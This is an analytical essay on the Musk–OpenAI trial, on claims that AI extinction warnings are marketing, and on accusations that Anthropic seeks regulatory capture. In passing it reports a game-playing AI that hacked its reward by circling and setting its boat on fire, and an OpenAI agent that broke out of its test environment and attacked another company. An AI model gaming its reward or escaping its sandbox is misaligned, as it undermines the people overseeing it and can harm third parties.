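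The draft announcement told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit". Their profits were capped at "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in what was left only after investors had reached the cap. The quoted line may have been an honest warning that investors could lose everything, but a reader would not guess the size of the cap from it, and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details.

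Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019 and had put in $13 billion by 2023. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had seen an early version of Altman's commercial plans in March 2018. He wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was not involved in the founders' quarrel, so his surprise suggests that the change was large, whatever the reasons for it.

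In 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, the kind of company the founders had called a b-corp. OpenAI says its nonprofit still controls the company and owns a stake worth about $130 billion, which is far more than Musk or any other donor gave it. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that someone who takes a million dollars from a bank can't defend himself by pointing to the $100 million he left behind.

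Brockman testified on 4 May that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. That is about thirty times the sum in his 2017 note, and roughly 3.5% of a company valued at $852 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo asked him why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit. Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears", according to the headline of Zeff's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

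The $30 billion is weak evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2017. Scott testified that even after Musk left, most people at Microsoft doubted OpenAI's claims, so a founder could not have counted on such a sum. But it gives Brockman an enormous financial interest in OpenAI's success now, and readers should bear that in mind when he talks about how fast the company should go.

### What the court decided

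The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of 18 May and in under two hours found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it at once. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment "as untimely". The claim against Microsoft also failed.

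The law gave Musk three years to sue. He publicly complained in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", nearly four years before he filed the federal suit in August 2024.

The Decoder (2026) reports that jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had been a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had acted from greed. Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt as saying that the finding confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!"

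Musk said in May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle to win, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. An appeal on that point would also leave open what the founders wanted.

### Money, rivals and fear

Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had only pretended to share his concerns about AI, so his lawyers had good reason to look for a note in which either man privately dismissed the dangers. Neither the judge's order nor OpenAI's reply quotes one. This is some evidence against the charge of insincerity, but it isn't conclusive, because the trial was about a charity and people seldom write down that they don't believe something.

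Greed alone does not fit Brockman's notes very well, at least in the extracts that OpenAI chose. In November 2017 he ranked three options: a b-corp with an "appropriate control structure", then a "non-profit w/ lots of funding", then "us quitting and doing our own thing". He preferred the nonprofit to leaving, even though a nonprofit could not have given him shares and leaving might have let him start his own company. According to the same day's notes, Altman had only "weakly held views" about the structure and mostly wanted to keep Brockman and Sutskever motivated. That would be odd if he was after a fortune, since the structure affected whether OpenAI could pay him one.

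The papers show a wish to beat rivals more consistently than a wish for money. In 2015 the rival was Google, and by late 2017 it was also Musk, who seemed ready to build AGI at Tesla. Brockman hoped to show Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at", meaning raising money. In The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, similarly recalled Brockman asking how OpenAI would win. A recollection is weaker evidence than a note made at the time, but this one fits the notes. People who want to win may still fear the technology, and may tell themselves that winning is how to make it safe.

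The founders' priorities also shifted as the company grew. In 2015 they wanted a foundation to own the technology. By February 2022, Altman was sharing plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI as it became "a more commercial effort", and one aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI did not go that far. But the founders had set up the nonprofit to guard against private interests, and about six years later Altman was treating its control as a problem to solve. The papers do not record a specific moment when he or Brockman chose money over safety, and both could have believed in the danger throughout.

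## The 2023 extinction statement and the claim that it was marketing

Long before the Musk trial, many critics had concluded that the public warnings of OpenAI's founders were a sales pitch. In May 2023, the heads of three competing AI companies gave these critics another reason for suspicion by signing the same one-sentence statement about human extinction.

### The sentence and its signatories

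The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the sentence on 30 May. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

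Many of the other signatories had no AI product to sell. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton, as well as a US congressman and a former UN disarmament chief. The climate writer Bill McKibben, who also signed, told PBS that after the world failed to heed early warnings about climate change, it seemed smart to think AI through in advance. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign. Neither did Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

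The statement originated outside the companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that it went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and only later reached the companies. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped push for it and told PBS that people used to mock him for worrying about such things.

Hendrycks kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the details could sign it. He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". But DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that the statement left out what the risks were, how to reduce them and who should do so.

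Executives could sign the May statement without committing to do anything. Two months earlier, another open letter had asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months, and few people at the leading companies signed it. The executives may have honestly thought a pause was unworkable. But their signatures on the May statement don't show whether they meant it, so anyone who wants to know has to look at other evidence.

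### The case that it was marketing

The technology columnist Brian Merchant made the fullest version of the accusation in *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), two months before the statement. He argued that when a chief executive keeps saying on stage how worried he is about his own product, the fear helps sell it in two ways. People, he wrote, want to try something that might "unravel the world as we know it". More importantly, big companies buy automation because they fear that their competitors will get it first. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who found that this fear drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

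He also argued that if OpenAI's leaders were really afraid of their technology, they would not "slap it onto a search engine" that billions of people can use.

Merchant's best point is about business customers, but it mostly concerns their fear of competitors rather than of extinction. A manager who worries that a rival will use AI to cut its wage bill has a reason to buy AI. The fear that AI will kill everyone is a reason to buy it only insofar as the warning implies that the software is powerful. OpenAI's research on how many jobs its models might affect, which Merchant also cites, fits his theory better than talk of extinction does.

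There is some evidence that OpenAI has made its models sound scarier than they were. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examines an alarming anecdote in GPT-4's system card, a document that describes the model's training and failures. OpenAI left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped to produce the behaviour. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that the frightening stories in them may be "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission could also have been careless, but this complaint is more specific than most.

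Other critics said the warnings misdirect people's attention. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute called talk of superintelligence "a distraction technique". She argued that treating AI itself as the danger drew scrutiny away from the people and organisations building it, just as governments were drafting rules. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed what they thought was being ignored: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. According to Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, their later book adds that stories of doom flatter AI companies by casting them as humanity's saviours.

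The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a deeper objection in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, arguing that predictions of triumph and doom belong to the same ideology. People on both sides call AI "superhuman", though it has no feelings and no sense of its place in the world. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and Vallor thinks anyone who accepts this definition has reduced a human being to a list of paid tasks. She told New Humanist (2024) that AI systems are "mathematical mirrors" of our minds, not minds themselves.

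Vallor doesn't accuse anyone of lying. She raised her objection directly with Bengio at a conference in 2023, and she agrees with him that building unreliable AI into weapons and critical infrastructure is dangerous. She may also be right about how the word "superhuman" affects our idea of ourselves. But the argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on machines having feelings. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without feeling anything, and Häggström's argument assumes only a system that is better than people at tasks such as planning and persuading.

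Some of the critics also based their argument on the technology being weak. Hanna and Bender compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toys that give random answers to questions. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the agent that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company. But the extinction statement could still be marketing even if the technology is powerful, because companies exaggerate powerful products too.

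The critics disagree about whether the signatories were insincere. In *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the companies were bluffing, like someone in a bar shouting "hold me back!" Yet when the magazine asked him for a short summary, he replied, "They mean well. Most of them."

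### Whether people with nothing to sell are as worried

By October 2026 company leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the accusation had come back. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that all the stories about a corporate conspiracy are "clearly false". He proposed three tests: whether experts outside the companies are equally concerned, whether the leaders said the same things before they had companies, and whether the supposed plot would make business sense.

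Alexander's examples of experts include Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio now warn the public full-time, while LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until May 2023. He left so that he could speak freely, and Bengio is a professor. Alexander also lists researchers who quit AI companies to raise the alarm, some of them at great financial cost. If money explained people's views on extinction, we would expect LeCun to be more worried than Hinton and Bengio.

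These are a handful of famous people, so surveys are more useful. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented work at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of AI researchers from the same year, which came to a very different conclusion. When asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, ahead of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Of the researchers surveyed, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled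 its risks.

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,580 presenters at large AI conferences | 4,260 people who had posted AI-related papers online |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 (June and July) |
| Question | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | What one thing most worries you? |
| Form of answer | A probability | Free text, which the team sorted into categories |
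| Result | Over half said 10% or more | 3.4% named existential risk |

Both results can be true of the same people, because Grace and colleagues measured how likely researchers think an AI catastrophe is, while O'Donovan and colleagues measured how many named it as their biggest worry. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe and a 95% chance that it will flood the next election with fake videos. She may well name the videos as her biggest worry, in which case she would count towards Grace's majority but not towards O'Donovan's 3.4%.

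The way O'Donovan's team sorted the answers widens the gap. They used about fifty categories and counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, whereas Grace's question combines extinction and disempowerment. One respondent wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team filed under "safety". The three closest categories add up to at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into several. That is still a small minority, but it would be the fourth most common worry.

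O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey in Grace's series, from 2023, which asked 2,778 researchers the same kind of question. They object that it treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. The complaint about forecasting is serious, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction will still give a percentage when asked for one, and "10%" may mean little more than "I can't rule it out".

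But the open question has the opposite weakness, because someone who is very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about war appears in the results as not worried about extinction at all. Neither sample is ideal. Only about 5% of the people O'Donovan's team invited completed the survey, and the sample included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields.

The surveys show that many academics with no product to promote think extinction is a real possibility. They also suggest that company leaders talk about it far more than most researchers would choose to. A critic could fairly ask why a worry that so few researchers put first gets so much public attention. Part of the reason must be the fame of the people who signed the 2023 statement.

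O'Donovan's survey also found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries *too much* about AI's risks. This is awkward for critics who say the companies wanted to spread fear, because it suggests that the companies had not persuaded their own researchers to join in.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander's second test works best for Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. The transcript is 62 pages long. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he had nothing to advertise.

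In July 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours*, "I mainly work on safety." The safety team was then just him and one colleague, and a third person was about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety to get ahead, and he hoped to persuade them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, the former OpenAI employee who remembers Brockman asking how the company would win. Hedley had been presenting a plan for AI companies to form a coalition, which might one day work with an international body like NATO.

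According to Alexander, Amodei spent these years arguing with colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. Merchant treats OpenAI's secrecy about its models as part of the image it was selling to the public. If Alexander's account is right, at least Amodei was also arguing against release inside the company, where doing so annoyed his bosses and did not attract customers.

After this, it is very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fear to promote Anthropic. The test is less decisive for Altman, because he published his blog post calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity only months before he co-founded OpenAI. And a belief that someone held in 2013 may have faded by 2026, or he may now repeat it because his employees and investors expect him to.

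### Whether fear is good for business

Alexander's remaining argument is that if these plots were real, "they would be incredibly dumb." One way to check this is to see how often other executives talk about extinction. If such talk helps sell AI, those with the most AI to sell should do it constantly.

The journalist Garrison Lovely collected public remarks by the leaders of the largest technology firms for *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024). At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and their shares had soared since the release of ChatGPT. Lovely found that Musk was the only current leader of these firms who had explicitly said that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

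Most of the others played the danger down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told The New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Tim Cook of Apple avoided the question. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, saying that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

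In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by pushing into AI. He evidently thought that talk of AI doom was bad for business, and because he said so in private, this is better evidence than anything the executives told reporters.

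Lovely's comparison is strong evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon already had customers who trusted them and could lose a lot from a scare, while a start-up that needed billions of dollars and the best researchers might gain from seeming to work on the most important technology in history. One of Lovely's readers similarly suggested that executives' views on extinction might follow their market strategies.

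Lovely's partial answer is that both Altman and Amodei became more optimistic in public as their companies grew. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and above all the fear of regulation pushed the founders to sound more cheerful. But a critic can reply that the start-ups dropped the warnings once they no longer needed them. Two years later the leaders were issuing dire warnings again, and critics said this was also for the money. If the marketing theory can explain both an increase and a decrease in warnings, neither is evidence for it.

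The executives' dealings with governments reveal more about their motives than the volume of their warnings does. Altman spent the spring of 2023 asking for regulation. He also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over proposed EU rules that he said went too far, then partly took the threat back. A person can sincerely want regulation and still dislike a particular law. But Altman was getting public credit for wanting rules while resisting those proposed, which would be a sensible business strategy whether or not he feared extinction.

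Alexander's tests therefore don't fully support his verdict of "clearly false". They are strong evidence against the claim that AI leaders made up a danger they don't believe in, but they don't rule out that leaders who believe in the danger also use it to sell their products. Similarly, a doctor who has warned for twenty years that sugar is harmful might start a company that makes a sugar substitute and repeat the warning in its advertisements. Her years of warnings would show that she is sincere, but the advertisements could still exaggerate the harm.

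He also includes the distraction charge among the stories that his tests refute. His tests do bear on the claim about motive, that the companies talk about extinction to keep plagiarism and water use out of the news. But warnings could crowd out other problems even if everyone who gives them is honest, and finding out whether they do requires measuring where people's attention goes.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

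Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to turn the distraction charge into an argument with explicit premises. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
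- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. The conclusion follows from these premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but executives were already powerful in other industries, where they usually play down risks. Politicians have still acted on other AI harms. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that attention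 is not always fixed, so concern about one danger may increase concern about another. They concede that there could be some distraction, because a measure that helps with bias may do nothing about extinction.

The California example is their best, because it shows a politician putting present harms ahead of future ones in an actual decision. Their evidence about general trends is weaker. They point out that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction was increasing. But if ChatGPT made people pay more attention to everything about AI, interest in present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause. This is a reason to check their examples, though most are public acts that anyone can look up.

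Experiments avoid the problem of not knowing what would have happened otherwise. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

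The stories about extinction made people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction charge were right. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

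One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. That result would be troubling on its own, but the third experiment, which was larger, repeated the measurement and found a small rise of 0.11 points that could easily have been chance.

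This is good evidence that reading a few alarming stories does not make ordinary people stop caring about deepfakes or lost jobs. But the participants read only five short items and answered immediately, while the public has had years of such coverage. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislator with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose among them.

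The critics were mostly worried about those choices. Aitken was talking about regulation, and Hanna and Bender were writing for policymakers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. At least one official agenda, that of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, did emphasise existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this by comparing the event to a climate summit that puts global warming ahead of air pollution. The comparison is reasonable if the risk is real, but a critic who thinks extinction is science fiction would see the summit as a clear case of distraction.

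## Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think Anthropic aims its warnings at legislators more than at customers. They believe it frightens governments into passing rules that only the richest developers can afford to follow. The most prominent of these critics is David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026.

### How regulation can protect a company

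Regulatory capture happens when a firm or industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), and he thought capture was the usual outcome. The few companies in an industry each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they organise to get it, while each of their millions of customers loses too little to fight back. Companies may want subsidies or fixed prices, and they often want the government to keep new competitors out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly which routes. Congress created the board in 1938, and it had still not let in a new major airline when Stigler wrote.

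Sacks alleges something less direct. Nobody would forbid start-ups to compete, but the rules would impose costs that are about the same for every company, whatever its size. Suppose a law makes AI developers test their models, hire outside evaluators and publish reports, and that this costs each of them $10 million a year. With invented revenues for three developers, the burden looks like this:

| | Large developer | Mid-sized developer | Small developer |
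|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $600 million | $40 million |
| Burden if the law covers everyone | 0.05% of revenue | 1.7% | 25% |
| Burden if it exempts companies under $500 million | 0.05% | 1.7% | None |

If the law covers everyone, the small developer may well have to close or sell itself. The large one could come out ahead, since losing a competitor could be worth more to it than the $10 million cost. The exemption reverses this for the small developer but doesn't help the mid-sized one, which is probably the rival the large developer fears most. Still, few companies fail because of a cost of 1.7%.

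### Clark, Sacks and Amodei

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, set off the dispute on 13 October 2025 by publishing a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), in his newsletter. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark said that when we turn on the light, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was "deeply afraid". He also recalled a game-playing program that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The program was supposed to win a boat race, but it drove its boat in circles and repeatedly set it on fire because that scored more points.

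Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark's speech doesn't fit that description very well. He asked the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to children and users' mental health, and publish what they know about misaligned systems. He did not ask for licences or government approval, which would be much harder for a small company to get. But a suspicious reader could point to his remark that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", followed by his prediction that a crisis would surely come.

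Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, a venture capitalist who sits on Microsoft's board, soon came to the company's defence. Amodei (2025) responded on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* wrongly calls this a profit threshold, which would have exempted any company that was losing money, however large.

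Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, since tens of thousands of them are its customers. This argument is weaker, because most of those start-ups build products on Claude, Anthropic's model. A company could want many start-ups of that kind and still want fewer that train competing models.

### Sacks's later accusations

The argument resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, said that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge of capture and said a regulator would leave models waiting in long queues, as drivers do at an American department of motor vehicles. He also said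 that he and his allies thought frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but he blamed the cost of computing. If he is right, compliance costs would add little to large companies' existing advantage, because a start-up that can't afford $10 million for testing can't afford to train a frontier model either.

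Kahn sided with Amodei and noted that San Francisco regulates restaurants but still has more than 3,000 of them. He conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison somewhat understates how much regulation could limit competition in AI, since opening a restaurant takes far less money than training a frontier model, and a rule that closed one restaurant in twenty would still leave diners with plenty of choice.

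In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to do so by themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed a system of government approval, preferring product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. This would meet his objection to fixed costs, since a company whose products hurt nobody would pay little. But liability is poorly suited to extinction, because no one would be left to sue, and even in a smaller catastrophe a company cannot pay out more than it has.

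Sacks made his most specific objection after Amodei published a second essay on slowing down, at the end of November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei's plan would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models. He said it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He has a point about any rule that applies separately to each model. If testing costs $2 million per model, a lab with one very profitable model can easily pay that, but a firm that adapts fifty small models for clients would have to pay $100 million. Whether he is right about a particular plan depends on whether it covers small custom models.

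### What the companies did about actual laws

If costly rules protect the biggest companies, we would expect those companies to support them. Two California bills have tested this. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In September 2025 Newsom signed the lighter SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety protocols.

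| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it | Opposed it | Opposed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it | Lobbied against it | Did not endorse it | Lobbied against it |
| Overriding state AI laws (2025) | Opposed the ten-year ban | Asked the White House for federal rules to override state ones | Asked the White House for federal rules to override state ones | Lobbied for the ban |

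The disagreement continued in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

This is nearly the opposite of what the fixed-cost theory predicts. In October 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, while Google's parent company had taken in about $350 billion in 2024. Relative to revenue, a $10 million compliance bill would have been about fifty times larger for Anthropic, yet Google was the one asking for fewer state rules. SB 53 may have cost Anthropic nothing extra, because Anthropic already published a safety framework. But OpenAI, Google and Meta did too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over them.

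The exemptions also make it unlikely that the Californian laws would have crushed small competitors. Amodei exaggerated slightly when he said SB 53 applied only to the very largest companies. A smaller developer that trains a model with enough computing power still has to publish a short report on it and notify the state of serious incidents, but few small companies can afford that much computing.

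In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047. It objected to a planned state agency and to penalties for companies that had not yet caused any harm. A company that wanted to burden its rivals with regulation would have had little reason to request these changes, but they would have suited a company that wanted to avoid regulation itself.

Political donations follow a similar pattern. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI laws, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had been accusing AI companies of seeking a cartel since 2023. Meta set up its own political committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public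 First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation shows that Anthropic wants regulation, since $20 million is a lot to spend on pretending to want it. It is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motive, because a company seeking regulatory capture would also fund candidates who favour regulation.

### The leaked bill

The most damaging evidence against Anthropic comes from people who want stricter rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. The government would need a federal court's approval to block a dangerous model, and the court would have to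 consider how blocking it might harm the developer, users and the public. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

The draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recent public position. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal regime at least as strict as the strongest measures the framework proposed. Anthropic also wanted the government to develop standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. The part about going to court is less of a retreat, because the framework had already listed court action as one way to stop an agency from abusing its power.

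Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at greater length, saying that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that when a company circulates a bill, it shows Congress what it is asking for.

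Stigler would readily have called this an attempt at capture. Hashim complains that Anthropic wants rules that would hardly constrain it, while Sacks describes a different kind of capture, in which Anthropic wants rules too burdensome for small companies. A self-certified evaluator would probably be cheap, so a start-up could hire one too.

Hashim attributes the draft to both business interests and fear of an erratic government. The Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. After that, a company might want a judge to check the government's decisions, even if it had no intention of hurting competitors. It might also be sincerely worried about AI and still protect itself first when drafting a law.

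### Three proposals from three rivals

By the middle of July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all published plans for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares them by the institutions they would copy:

- Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful systems for four kinds of danger, and the government could block a release.
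- Hassabis's model was FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain that the industry pays for FINRA and a government commission supervises it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.
- Altman's model was the International Atomic Energy Agency. An American-led forum would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

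Any of these proposals could favour the leading companies, whatever the intent. As Axios points out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. A 30-day wait is also harder on a start-up that is running out of money than on Google. Under Hassabis's plan, companies that pay for the standards body may also expect a say in its standards. Altman's plan might require a new developer to get certification from a forum that its established competitors had helped design.

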